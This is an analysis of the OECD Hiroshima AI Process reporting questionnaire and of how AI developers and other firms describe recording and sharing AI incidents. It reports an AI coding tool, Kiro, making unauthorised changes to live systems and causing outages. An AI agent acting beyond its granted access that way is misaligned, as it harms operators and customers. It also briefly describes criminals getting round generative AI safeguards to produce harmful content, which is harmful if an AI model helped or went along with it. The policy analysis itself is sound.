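Question 3 is about whether an organisation has mechanisms to receive reports of risks, incidents or vulnerabilities from third parties, or to share them. The answers are both, receiving only, sharing only, no, and not applicable. For the first time, readers can count how many organisations have a channel in each direction, but they still can't count how many share incidents, because a company that exchanges tips about new attacks on its models but never discusses an actual failure can truthfully answer "both".

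Organisations that answer yes continue to the grid in 3A. It has 12 rows for possible stakeholders, including the company's employees, users, business customers, suppliers, industry forums, researchers, auditors, civil society groups, the media and the general public, plus a row for others. Two columns show whether each group always has access to the reporting mechanisms or only "ad hoc/as relevant".

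The rows for authorities restore an option that version 1 lacked. One row is for public authorities, and the OECD's examples are the offices that take reports of security incidents and data breaches. Another is for supervisory authorities, such as data protection regulators. Many companies already have a legal duty to report to these bodies, so a tick may only mean that the company obeys the law on data breaches. The grid does not list national AI safety institutes, although the OECD names them in the form's questions about sharing test results and reducing risks.

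Another row covers standards bodies and initiatives with many kinds of members. Its examples are "OECD.AI/incidents" (the OECD's public site on AI incidents) and the technical standards bodies ISO/IEC and IEEE. A company that works on an ISO standard would tick the same box as one that sends incident reports to the OECD, so the OECD could not tell from the grid alone whether a company uses its incident site.

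The wording of 3A is also ambiguous. The OECD asks which stakeholders a company's reporting mechanisms may be "accessible to", so a tick beside "public authorities" could mean that the company reports incidents to them or that they can report a fault to the company. A blank row is just as hard to interpret, because the grid has no "never" column and no asterisk marking it as compulsory.

The written answers in 3B could clear up some of this. In them, companies explain how they decide who gets access and when, for example based on a law, an internal policy or the level of risk, and give web addresses or instructions for submitting reports. If every company answered fully, the filings would also serve as a directory of where to report problems with their AI systems.

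In question 3C, companies tick how they share "relevant information": publicly, through partnerships that may involve confidentiality agreements, by reporting to regulators, or in some other way. In 3D, they describe the type of information they share. The OECD does not ask them to distinguish incident reports from test results and safety research, though a complete answer to 3D would do so.

Version 2.0 drops version 1's direct question about public incident reporting. That question had its own yes-or-no box in the 2024 draft and was the last sentence of 4f in version 1. The nearest equivalent in version 2.0 is the "Publicly" box in 3C, which applies to relevant information of any kind. A company that publishes AI safety papers but reports no incidents publicly can tick it. The new form produces tidier data, but nobody can use that box to count the companies that report incidents to the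 public.

The OECD recommends question 3 to both kinds of developer, and to others only "where relevant". This gap is odd because the organisation using a system will often see the harm first, as a bank would if an AI agent sent its customers' money to the wrong accounts.

Three other questions deal with finding and fixing problems. In question 4, organisations tick how they encourage people to disclose risks and incidents, from cash rewards to legal protection for researchers who report vulnerabilities, and they give links in 4A. Question 12, on managing vulnerabilities, includes boxes for sharing them with partners, reporting to authorities "when relevant", and having criteria for escalating a problem, for instance by reporting it outside the company. The same information would be useful for incidents, but question 12 covers weaknesses in a system, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

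Question 13, on the response after release, replaces the old question 2h and covers much less. Its specific boxes are for monitoring, analysing the root cause of problems, and emergency controls on AI agents, such as the ability to interrupt a series of actions. There is no specific box for notifying the people affected. The question has no asterisk and no required description, so a company that wrote a page about its response plan in 2025 could tick three boxes in 2026 or skip the question.

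The questionnaire covers incident records better. Question 23 is a yes-or-no question about whether the organisation documents the steps it takes, and those that answer yes must explain in 23A how they keep and use the records. They "may" also explain when an incident must go to senior leaders or to people outside the company. The code sets no threshold for external reporting, but a full answer to this optional part would reveal the company's own.

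| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using incident reports, including other organisations' | 1d: yes or no | 2: tick-box; 2B: required description | More specific |
| Receiving and sharing reports | 1e, 1f, 4e and 4f: open text | 3: one of five answers; 3A: grid; 3B and 3D: descriptions | Tick-boxes and more detail |
| Rewards for disclosing problems | Part of 1e: open text | 4: tick-boxes; 4A: links or details | Tick-boxes and more detail |
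| Response after release | 2h: open text | 13: tick-boxes | Less detail |
| Incident records | 4d: open text | 23: yes or no; 23A: description, with optional escalation thresholds | More specific |
| Telling authorities | No direct mention | Rows in 3A; a box in 3C; a box in 12 for vulnerabilities | New |
| Reporting incidents publicly | 4f: direct question | 3C: "Publicly", for any relevant information | Direct question removed |

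Like version 1, version 2.0 has no question about the number of incidents or what happened in them. The OECD does invite organisations to estimate one quantity, the staff time and money they spend on compliance each year.

### Rules on publication, checking and removal

The OECD publishes filings in full under both versions. In an early notice for version 1, it told organisations that they "should not" include confidential or proprietary data. By November 2026 it had changed this to "must not" and extended the rule to personal and "otherwise sensitive" information. Organisations also accept responsibility for anything they disclose by accident.

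These rules suit descriptions of company policy but make it hard to describe an actual incident, since a useful account may identify a customer, reveal an unfixed weakness, or explain how someone got past a safeguard. A company could still publish a summary with the names and technical details removed, but the questionnaire does not require one, and a company lawyer reading the rules would probably advise against it.

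Publication can also be slow. The OECD lists 16 filings for the second quarter of 2026 and published them all on 2 October. A three-month wait hardly matters for an annual description of company policy, but it would be far too long for news of a fault that other companies may share.

Under version 1, the secretariat never checked whether answers were true. In the new notice, the OECD states more bluntly that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. As a partial remedy, Bogen and colleagues had recommended that organisations say whether outsiders had audited any part of their filing, who had done so and what they had found, but version 2.0 has no question about this.

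Under the OECD's rules for version 1, it could ask an organisation for a complementary submission between annual filings and request supporting information that it would not publish. These powers were the closest the scheme came to a way of following up a particular incident. If newspapers had reported that a company's model had caused serious harm, the OECD could in principle have asked the company to update its filing, or to show privately that it had followed the procedure it described. But the rules contain no criteria for making such a request and no arrangement for passing the information to governments.

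An organisation could lose its place under the HAIP Brand for ignoring a request for a complementary submission or missing the annual deadline. It is unclear whether these rules still apply. In June 2026, after the launch of version 2.0, the OECD still displayed the old rules in full, under a heading about the pilot of the new version. The notice it displayed with the list of filings in November does not mention complementary submissions, non-public information or removal. The annual requirement also seems to have softened, since the OECD (2026) now says organisations "are invited to update their reports annually".

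There is little sign that the OECD has used these powers. No organisation appears twice in its list in the same year, so the list shows no complementary submissions. The OECD could have asked for non-public information without the public knowing.

Despite the annual deadline, nine of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025 had not filed again by 30 November 2026, more than 12 months after the OECD published their filings. Five of the nine (ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank) had pledged in May to complete version 2.0. The other four include the Israeli developer AI21. The OECD still lists the nine organisations' old filings, but this does not prove that it has never imposed the penalty for missing the deadline, which was removal from the separate brand page.

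## What the largest American developers said

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft filed in April 2025, and Amazon followed on 31 October. All five answered version 1 of the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues list 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI, 28 for Google, 23 for Amazon and 10 for Anthropic. Microsoft's filing was the longest of the 24 in their table, and only one was shorter than Anthropic's.

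All five companies answered "yes" to question 1d, which asks whether they use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks. The OECD allowed only a yes or a no, so these answers provide little information. The companies differ much more in how they describe their own records and whom they tell when something goes wrong.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) does not explain the company's "yes" to 1d. The closest it comes is an answer on security, which lists monitoring industry threat intelligence among the ways the company manages vulnerabilities. The report is clearer about how outsiders can report problems. Users can fill in a form when a model behaves unexpectedly, security researchers can follow a published disclosure policy, and a bounty programme rewards some of their findings.

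OpenAI gave one of the fuller answers of the five on incident records. It logs "significant reported incidents", investigates them, reviews the root cause and the corrective action, and passes the lessons to the relevant teams. It also keeps the records for internal audits and as evidence for two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, so outside auditors probably see some of them. But OpenAI does not define "significant", so a reader can't tell whether the company would log a case in which a chatbot persuaded one person to stop taking their medication.

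In its answers to 4e and 4f, the two questions on sharing, OpenAI says it tells business customers and partners directly, for example through its support service. For vulnerabilities it uses coordinated disclosure, which normally means telling whoever can fix a flaw before making it public. It shares information with industry groups, civil society partners and research forums "when appropriate". It tells the public "occasionally", and for incidents "with broader impact", through blog posts or statements such as postmortems. It decides how much to disclose by weighing transparency against security and its confidentiality obligations.

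This is a reasonable description of how a large company behaves, and it gives a fair idea of the options OpenAI considers, but it is much less useful for predicting what the company would do in a particular case. OpenAI sets no threshold for "broader impact" and no time limit, so almost any decision about a real incident would be consistent with the filing.

OpenAI promises "regulatory or legal disclosures, where required", but does not name a regulator or a law. A government with a reporting law can expect to hear from the company, but the phrase does not indicate whether OpenAI would inform a government without one.

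OpenAI is more specific elsewhere in the filing, where it says it reports confirmed child sexual abuse material to authorities such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit that acts as a national clearing house for such reports. This reporting covers only one kind of content, and US law already requires it of online services. In a separate answer about evaluations, OpenAI mentions sharing "certain insights" about malicious use of its platform with peers, industry groups and relevant authorities, but names none of them.

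OpenAI also mentions agreements it made in August 2024 with the US and UK AI safety institutes. Its filing mentions no other arrangements with a named foreign government body. The company describes the agreements' purpose as research, testing and evaluation, and doesn't mention incidents. An institute that tests a model before release may well learn about dangerous capabilities, but it wouldn't necessarily hear about a failure six months later.

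The most concrete information about things that have gone wrong is in OpenAI's answer to question 4g, which is about sharing research and best practices. The answer links to the company's reports on people who misused its models, including a covert Iranian influence operation and hackers with ties to governments. Anyone who read only the answers on incidents would miss these reports, which show that OpenAI has repeatedly published accounts of actual misuse.

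### Anthropic

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is mostly references to the company's Transparency Hub, a part of its website. Eight questions in version 1 mention incidents. Anthropic answered one, 1d, with the required "yes" and referred readers to the Hub for the other seven.

Five of those seven answers refer to a part of the Hub called "Post-Deployment Monitoring", and three refer to "Information Sharing on Risks and Threats" (one answer cites both). The filing itself therefore does not describe how Anthropic records incidents. Question 4d is about whether the company documents the steps it takes, and the OECD's page does not show whether it does.

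Anthropic added one substantive sentence under 4f, saying that as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum it had signed an agreement on sharing information about "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". The agreement gives Anthropic an ongoing way to share such information with other developers. The filing describes no comparable arrangement with governments, customers or the public.

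Answering with links makes sense because Anthropic can update its website whenever its practices change, while a filing may stay unchanged for a year. Linking to a single account of its practices also saves it from writing a slightly different version for every voluntary scheme. The organisations that tested the questionnaire in 2024 had asked the OECD to allow links.

In the PDF of its filing, Anthropic (2025) links all seven answers to the same web page on its voluntary commitments, so the reader has to find the relevant part. More importantly, the company can rewrite that page at any time without filing again. Someone who opens the link in 2027 will see Anthropic's practices at that time, which may differ from the ones it was describing in April 2025. That makes it hard for outsiders to use the filing to monitor how the company applies the code over time, which is the filing's main purpose.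 It is also unclear whether a company that attests to the truth of its answers is attesting to later versions of a linked page.

### Google

Google answered "yes" to question 1d and explained its answer in a comment at the end of the first part of its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), because the form had no room beside the question. Most of the comment is about feedback from users, who can rate an answer with a thumbs up or down and add a remark. Google also mentions its Vulnerability Reward Program, which it had updated to encourage reports about AI products, and the Frontier Model Forum agreement.

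Only the last of these involves reports from other organisations, which 1d specifically mentions. A user's thumbs down can lead a company to discover an incident, but it doesn't show that Google learns from failures at other companies. Google's description of the Forum agreement covers the same three subjects as Anthropic's: threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances.

Google answered "yes" to the question about records and described "mature incident management and crisis response capabilities". It assesses problems across its products after launch and uses what it learns to improve its models and procedures. It also keeps central repositories that track where its models and data came from. These would help an engineer trace a fault, but they aren't incident records, and Google does not say what information it records about an incident or how long it keeps that information.

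Google answered question 4e, on sharing information about vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, by citing the Forum agreement and its own participation in Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index scores developers on how open they are about their models, so it is a poor example of sharing incident information.

Google's answer to 4f is better. Google has published information about "incidents and mitigations" on its company blog, The Keyword, and links to an example. It has also published incident information on Google Cloud Service Health, a public page about disruptions to its cloud services. An official or customer in any country can read that page without asking Google's permission or belonging to a forum, which makes it more accessible than most of the arrangements in the five filings. But the page is best suited to outages, and it would be an odd place to announce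 that a Google model had given dangerous medical advice while the service ran normally.

Neither answer mentions telling a government about an incident. Google does list the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) among the organisations it works with on safety practices and standards, and credits it with proposing the approach behind Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Google's omission is weak evidence about whether it reports incidents to governments, because version 1 did not ask about governments directly and Google has legal reporting duties whether or not it mentions them.

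### Microsoft

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has the most detailed answers of the five on incidents. Researchers can report problems through a portal, and employees can report them in several ways, one of them anonymous. Expert teams assess the reports. If a report warrants a response, specialists coordinate work to find the cause, fix the problem and communicate about it.

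After each incident, Microsoft reviews it and lists repairs. It sorts these by severity into short-, medium- and long-term work, and a dedicated team tracks the short- and medium-term repairs until they are complete. Senior executives see the reviews. When the company confirms a problem in one AI service, it opens "companion cases" for other services that use similar models, so their teams can check for the same fault.

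Microsoft's companion cases do on a small scale what incident sharing is supposed to do. One team's failure becomes a warning to others that may have the same weakness, and somebody is responsible for checking. Microsoft can do this because all the teams belong to one company. Nothing in the code prompts a hospital in Japan or a rival developer to check when the fault is in a model they also use.

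Microsoft also reported that no "incident-level events in 2024 were a result of AI system malfunctions" or of problems during harmless use. It said every incident involved people trying to get round security measures or misuse its products. These people ranged from lone individuals to coordinated networks, and often exploited differences between the safety systems of different AI products.

None of the other four companies gave a summary of this kind, and the form did not ask for one. Microsoft does not explain how serious an event must be to count as "incident-level", so its statement does not show that its AI products never malfunctioned in a way that harmed someone. A company with a high threshold could make the same statement after a year of minor failures. Microsoft also did not give the number of incidents, although it did report that in 2024 employees referred 396 proposed or existing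 uses of AI to an internal team that reviews sensitive cases.

Microsoft wrote that it discloses incidents to "appropriate government agencies" when required. Like OpenAI, it did not name the agencies or the laws that require disclosure.

Microsoft said it had recently signed the Frontier Model Forum agreement. It also runs the Microsoft Active Protections Program, which gives members details of security vulnerabilities before the company's monthly update so that they can protect users of their own security products sooner. If Microsoft finds a flaw that affects another organisation's product, it tells that organisation directly. It shares common threats and research with other AI model providers "when appropriate".

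The Active Protections Program is the best example in the five filings of a channel for which readers can see who receives what, when, and why. It covers software vulnerabilities, and Microsoft does not claim that it carries reports of AI incidents. But it shows that a company can share sensitive information with a limited group on a regular schedule before publication.

Under 4f, Microsoft described an actual case in which it accused an international group of exploiting customers' login details that had been exposed on public websites. A Virginia court unsealed the complaint in January 2025. The group used the details to get into accounts with generative AI services, changed what the services could do, and resold access along with instructions for producing harmful content. Microsoft revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. The court let Microsoft seize a website central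 to the operation, and in February the company named four of the main developers of the group's tools.

This account is specific enough for another AI company to learn from, since it describes how the attackers got in, what they did with the access and how Microsoft responded. Microsoft could probably be so open because the facts were already in a public court document, it was the plaintiff, and criminals had caused the harm. An account of a fault in Microsoft's own model would have been harder to write and more useful to opposing lawyers.

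### Amazon

Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mainly covers Nova, a family of AI models that Amazon sells through its cloud business. Its answers on incidents are the vaguest of those that companies wrote out instead of replacing with links.

Amazon answered "yes" to question 4d, on whether and how the company documents the steps it takes. It described procedures for sorting, escalating, reviewing and resolving reported problems. Its teams share information about abuse and emerging risks with one another, which helps them track patterns. Amazon's description of a consistent process implies that it documents its steps, but it doesn't say what the records contain.

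On sharing, Amazon described "reporting and notification mechanisms and cross-industry collaboration" under 4e and a "structured approach" under 4f. It did not say what the mechanisms are or who receives the notifications. For 4e, the PDF of its filing cites the security sections of several product documents and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. For 4f, it cites the framework's section on information sharing and best practices. The framework is mainly about preventing incidents, as it sets out how Amazon will keep its most advanced models from exposing capabilities that could cause severe harm.

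Amazon gives names only in the first part of its filing. Under 1f, it lists the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI (a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups) and forums run by government agencies such as NIST, which it describes as places to share findings and adopt other companies' recommendations. Under 1e, it mentions "threat sharing with other providers and government agencies" as part of its defence against cyberattacks. Like OpenAI's remark about sharing insights into malicious use with relevant authorities, this statement is not limited to sharing "when required". It would be more useful if Amazon had named an agency.

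A later event shows how much the filing leaves out. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had an outage involving Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the OECD's separate incident monitor, reports at least two outages, one lasting 13 hours, after Kiro made unauthorised changes to live systems. The entry's summary is AI-generated and comes with a warning that it does not represent official views.

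Amazon disputed parts of this story in a public post. It called the *Financial Times*' claim of a second event affecting its cloud business "entirely false" and played down the impact. It attributed the problem to badly configured access controls, which it said could have caused trouble with any developer tool. It also described new safeguards, including a rule that a colleague must review access to live systems. Amazon said it examines such events under a procedure called Correction of Error, even when customers notice nothing.

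The post gives a better account of how Amazon learns from failures than the company's answer to 4d does. Amazon was evidently able to describe an incident, its cause and the remedy without giving away anything dangerous. But it was rebutting a newspaper report, and might not have published the same information unprompted. The filing could not have included the outage, which happened at least five weeks after Amazon submitted it, and a coding tool may fall outside the filing's focus on Nova. An annual update could have covered an event like this, however.

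### Four kinds of answer

The companies' statements about sharing fall into four kinds. Some describe a standing channel, an arrangement made with an identified recipient before anything goes wrong. Some describe sharing that the law requires, and others describe sharing that the company chooses to do in a particular case. The rest provide a link instead of an answer.

| Company | Standing channel to a named recipient | Where the law requires it | At the company's discretion | Link in place of an answer |
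|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, for child sexual abuse material | Regulatory or legal disclosures | Customers, partners, researchers, industry groups, unnamed authorities, the public | None in 4e or 4f |
| Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum members | None stated | None stated | All of 4e, most of 4f |
| Google | Frontier Model Forum members | None stated | The public, through a blog and a cloud status page | None in 4e or 4f |
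| Microsoft | Frontier Model Forum members; Active Protections Program members, for vulnerabilities | Appropriate government agencies | Other model providers, affected organisations, the public | None in 4e or 4f |
| Amazon | None clearly stated | None stated | Unnamed providers and government agencies, industry forums | Much of 4e and 4f |

Some of these placements are debatable. OpenAI's reports of child abuse material could equally go in the column for legal duties. Google's cloud status page is permanent, but Google does not say which incidents it will post there, so publication looks discretionary. Amazon describes the Frontier Model Forum as a place to exchange findings but does not mention the sharing agreement. The table covers only what the companies wrote in their filings, so it omits what a reader would learn from the pages Anthropic and Amazon link to.

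Most of the named recipients are other companies. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all rely on the Forum agreement and describe it in nearly the same words, without using the word "incident". A new trick for getting past a model's safeguards clearly fits their description, but an agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake fits less well, unless the company thinks the mistake reveals a vulnerability. OpenAI also helped found the Forum but doesn't mention the agreement in its answers on incidents.

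The companies may share more than the table suggests. The OECD forbids confidential material in filings, and an arrangement with a security agency may itself be confidential. Version 1 didn't ask companies to give cases, name recipients or discuss governments in particular. OpenAI wrote that it shares information "when appropriate", a qualification that also appears in the question. The companies were also among the first to fill in the form and had few earlier examples to follow.

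Still, the form allowed more specific answers. Without revealing a secret, a company could have written that it tells affected business customers within three days, or that its contact for serious incidents in the UK is the AI Security Institute. Microsoft's description of its Active Protections Program, which names a members' scheme and gives a monthly schedule, is about as specific and caused no evident difficulty. Companies more likely used vague phrases such as "when appropriate" because a specific published commitment could be held against them later.

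### Foreign governments and actual incidents

In their answers on incidents, none of the five companies names a foreign government or international body as a recipient of incident information. In their filings, OpenAI mentions the UK's AI institute in connection with testing, Google in connection with safety practices, and Amazon in connection with research funding. Several companies work with international standards bodies such as ISO. These relationships could help an official find the right person to call in an emergency, but the companies do not present them as channels for reporting incidents.

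The gap is clearest in Microsoft's Virginia case. Microsoft describes the people involved as part of a global network and covers a lawsuit, a court order and technical countermeasures in some detail, but it doesn't mention warning authorities in other countries. It may have warned them, but a Japanese or Italian official could not learn from the filing whether to expect a warning next time.

Only Microsoft describes an actual incident in its answers. OpenAI links to reports of real cases under a different question, and Google links to an example on its blog without describing it. Anthropic and Amazon mention no particular incident. In the cases that Microsoft and OpenAI chose, outsiders were misusing the companies' products. Such incidents are easier to publicise because the company appears as the one that caught the wrongdoer. Neither company offered an example in which its own model had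 failed during ordinary use.

The choice of examples affects what governments could learn from the filings, because misuse and malfunction call for different responses. A report about stolen login details helps other companies defend their accounts, while a report about an agent that exceeded its instructions would help anyone who had given a similar agent access to their systems.

### The second round

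The OECD published new filings by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 2 October 2026. A stored copy of the OECD's list from 30 November shows a fourth American entry from the same day, with no name. It is probably Google's, because the only other unnamed American entry is dated 18 April 2025, the date of Google's first filing. Amazon had not filed again by 30 November.

Microsoft answered version 2.0 of the form and, according to IT Brief Australia, said it had also contributed to the informal OECD-led task force that developed it.

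New question 2B requires developers to describe how they use other organisations' incident reports, so a bare "yes", as in the thinnest answers of 2025, is no longer enough. To show that it learns from other companies' failures, Google would need to describe more than feedback from its own users. Microsoft already had a good example in its companion cases, although those start with problems in its own services.

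Questions 3 to 3D are the most relevant to the gaps in the first round. If OpenAI and Microsoft fill in the optional grid in 3A, they will have to say more about sharing with governments than "when required." Google, which did not mention governments in its 2025 answers on incidents, can tick "public authorities" in the grid. But the grid has no field for an authority's country, so a company could tick that box with only American agencies in mind.

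Question 23A should lead developers to disclose more about their records, particularly Google, whose 2025 answer described its capabilities but not its documentation. OpenAI could use the optional part to explain what makes an incident "significant" enough to report to senior managers or outsiders. Anthropic could still refer readers to its Hub, since version 2.0 includes requests for links in several places.

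Anthropic's second filing is from the second quarter of 2026, before the company's October disclosures about incidents involving Claude. Unless Anthropic files an early update, its next regular opportunity to reflect those disclosures in its answers will be in 2027.

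## What other organisations said, and what studies of the filings found

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon made five of the 25 filings in the first round. The rest came from telecoms operators, software firms, consultancies, a South Korean school and others, many of which use or adapt models that someone else built. Since the users of a system often see the harm first, these organisations' answers on sharing incidents matter at least as much as those of the five companies.

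### Who has filed

Bogen and colleagues studied 24 of the 25 filings. The Indian firm Infosys filed the other one in late December 2025, a month after they stopped counting. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. None had between 10 and 49, a size that covers many start-ups.

The OECD's list of 30 November 2026 has 35 filings dated 2026. Sixteen are from organisations that also filed in 2025, and 19 from newcomers. Ten of the 35 are French, compared with none in the first round, probably because France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. Japan has eight, the United States seven and Canada four. The list still has no organisation from Italy or the United Kingdom, although both governments helped write the code.

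Of the more than 50 organisations on the OECD's list of pledges for version 2.0, at least 20 had filed by 30 November. The most notable organisation that had not filed is Mistral AI, a French model developer that sat on the task force advising on the first questionnaire. The French IT firms Capgemini and Sopra Steria and the German online retailer Zalando had not filed either. None of them has broken its pledge, since the OECD accepts filings at any time. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, filed for the first time. Anthropic and NTT filed although they were not on the list.

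In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries in the Friends Group whose organisations the OECD's eligibility rules excluded from filing, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, even though their governments had endorsed the process. For three of the 13, all EU members, the position was unclear.

### Three Japanese companies

NTT, a Japanese telecoms group, belonged to the task force, so it had more influence on the questionnaire than most organisations that answered it. In the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), Muneki Nemoto of NTT says the company collaborates on managing AI risk rather than competing on it. One might expect a company with that attitude to share incidents widely.

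NTT wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it shares information with government, industry, academic institutions and, "as appropriate", other AI providers. It did not name a ministry or explain what would prompt it to contact one. It also gave exactly the same answer to the question about sharing research and best practices, so it is unclear whether NTT tells the government about its failures or only about its research.

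NTT said it keeps records of reported incidents, including an analysis of their root causes, and uses them to prevent repeats. It planned to share incident cases at meetings between the group's companies. It also planned help desks where people could report malfunctions, one for each project that uses a language model to answer questions from a customer's documents.

NTT deserves credit for saying in April 2025 that these were plans, because Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. NTT filed again in 2026, so outsiders can check whether the help desks and meetings exist. But even if NTT carried out all of these plans, it would share its incident cases only with other companies in the group.

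NEC, a Japanese technology company, wrote in its filing that it reports and explains problems to each customer and makes improvements. On incidents it added: "Not publicly shared." It also keeps the content, scope and frequency of its reports to customers confidential.

NEC's answer is disappointing for anyone who wants companies to share incidents, but it is useful because an official in Canada who reads it knows not to wait for a public notice from NEC. The official still can't tell from the filing whether NEC warns its other customers when one of them has a problem. If an NEC system failed at one bank, a second bank with the same system would want to know.

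NEC mentions sitting on Japanese ministries' committees and helping to write a guideline on the quality of machine learning. But it describes this as sharing general information, and it names no ministry as a recipient of incident reports.

KDDI, another telecoms operator, wrote in its filing that anyone can report a vulnerability or incident through its ordinary contact form, and gave the link. KDDI, NEC and NTT offer no reward for such reports.

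### A Canadian telecoms operator and an American software firm

TELUS, a Canadian telecoms operator, has an internal policy that requires staff to report AI incidents, and customers or anyone else can report them through its support lines. In its filing, the company described an incident response playbook that covers how to notify affected customers, other stakeholders and regulators. It did not name the regulators, but unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, it presented notifying them as part of its normal response, without adding "where required".

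TELUS was also clearer than most about when it might tell the public about incidents. It may publish information about "material" incidents if the law requires it, or if the law allows it and publication is in the public interest. The company still has broad discretion, because it decides what is material and what the public interest is. But a journalist could at least ask TELUS why it thought staying silent about a particular failure served the public.

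Of these organisations, only TELUS named a foreign government body in its answer on where it shares information about incidents. It listed six organisations and initiatives, including NIST's AI safety consortium and a group on AI and data standards at the Standards Council of Canada. Taken at face value, this means that a Canadian company shares incident information with an American agency.

That reading is probably too generous. TELUS gave nearly the same list in answer to the OECD's questions about technical standards, risk evaluation results and best practices. Salesforce, in its filing, describes the same consortium as a group of more than 280 organisations that develops guidelines and standards for measuring AI. TELUS staff may well discuss incidents there, but nothing in either filing suggests that the consortium collects incident reports.

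Salesforce sells customer management software, including AI agents, to other businesses. It records reported incidents, reviews them against its acceptable use policy and keeps logs of the reviews. That policy sets out what customers may not do with its products, so the procedure seems better suited to misuse than to mistakes an agent makes on its own.

Salesforce gives its customers an unusually good way to investigate problems themselves. They receive and control a record of the instructions sent to the AI, its responses and users' feedback. If a Salesforce AI agent sent a customer's clients the wrong prices, the customer could use the record to find out what had happened and could pass it to a regulator in its own country. The customer would have to notice the problem first, but would not have to wait for Salesforce to report or explain it.

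Salesforce publishes security advisories and runs public websites that show whether its services are working. Like Google's cloud status page, these websites are best suited to reporting outages. Salesforce also belongs to several information sharing and analysis centres, whose members exchange information about security threats. The company described these standing channels under best practices rather than incidents.

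| Organisation | Incident records | Whom it tells | Public reporting of incidents | Government bodies named in its answers on sharing incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTT | Details, risk analysis and root causes | Government, industry, academia and other AI providers | No direct answer | None |
| NEC | Procedures under its security escalation rules | Each customer concerned | None | None |
| TELUS | Records under its incident management programme | Affected customers, stakeholders and regulators | Material incidents, where the law requires or allows it | NIST, Standards Council of Canada |
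| Salesforce | Review logs | Customers and members of unnamed partnerships | Security advisories and service status | NIST |

All four companies answered "yes" when the OECD asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks. None described an actual AI incident in its answers on sharing. Their answers mostly fit the same categories as the American developers' answers and leave much to each company's discretion.

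### The smallest organisations

The three organisations with fewer than ten employees were MGOIT in Romania, Data Privacy and AI in Germany, and West Lake, a research and education service in the United States. Data Privacy and AI, a consulting firm, used the questionnaire to describe how it advises clients. Its nine-page filing was the shortest in Bogen and colleagues' table.

A consultancy of this kind has little to report about incidents in its own AI models, because it doesn't develop any. Its clients might have plenty to report, but it would normally owe them confidentiality. An organisation can therefore answer the questionnaire without adding any new information about incidents. TELUS Digital, a much larger business related to TELUS, is an even clearer example. It submitted 43 pages and marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

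Bogen and colleagues found that many small companies that do develop AI wrote in detail about testing and assessing risk, which they were good at, but much less about how they governed themselves. The questions on sharing incidents were in the governance section of version 1. A developer with eight staff may have no written rule about whom to call after a failure because everyone who would need to know works in the same room.

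### What three studies found

*Shaping trustworthy AI*, the OECD's early reading of the first 19 filings, found that incident management was "becoming increasingly transparent", as several companies published updates and took part in schemes for sharing threat information. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) later analysed 20 filings for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published that September. The OECD's summary of the analysis reported incident response plans, collaboration within the industry and "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures".

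These conclusions are hard to draw from the filings alone. "Increasingly" and "greater" imply a comparison with an earlier period, but these were the first filings, and the questionnaire did not ask what had changed. The OECD may have had other evidence of earlier practice. It was also describing what companies had written about themselves. The OECD runs the scheme, so it has an interest in the scheme appearing useful.

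Another of its findings, better supported and more helpful, is that companies that sell to consumers tended to publish information, while those that sell to other businesses mostly gave it to customers under contract. NEC fits this pattern closely. The pattern also explains why a government might learn little about a failure in business software even when the supplier has told everyone it thinks it should.

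After interviewing organisations that had filed, researchers at the University of Tokyo held a consultation meeting. Bogen and colleagues report 11 interviewees, four of them American and most of the rest Japanese. The slides in *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), by the university's Ema Lab, include thanks to 12 organisations, five of them American companies, so one may have helped without being interviewed.

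The organisations had varied reasons for taking part. The researchers proposed a system for ranking or scoring filings, but interviewees objected. The slides recommend making filings easier to compare while keeping the form flexible enough for different kinds of organisation. The objection is relevant to incidents because a published score would give a company another reason to leave out anything embarrassing. But the team heard only from organisations that had chosen to file, and those that benefited from the existing arrangement had little reason to want a ranking.

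Bogen and colleagues, who work mainly at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read the 24 filings, received 110 responses to a survey and interviewed people who had designed, used or observed the scheme. They found respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample doesn't represent the whole AI field. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail. The share would surely be much lower among people with no interest in AI policy.

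The Brookings study's main criticism was that most answers were general and hard to verify. For example, companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other figures showing how well these worked. The study also found that some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny, which had the staff to answer fully, gave less detail and pointed to documents they had already published. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. If anything, these ties make the criticism more credible, since it applies partly to the donors.

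None of the study's 21 survey questions mentions incidents, so it did not establish whether any company had changed its systems, or any official had acted, after reading about an incident in a filing. The authors listed the handling of bugs and incidents among the information that would help customers choose between AI suppliers. They also wanted companies to explain who makes decisions in high-risk situations and how staff escalate a problem.

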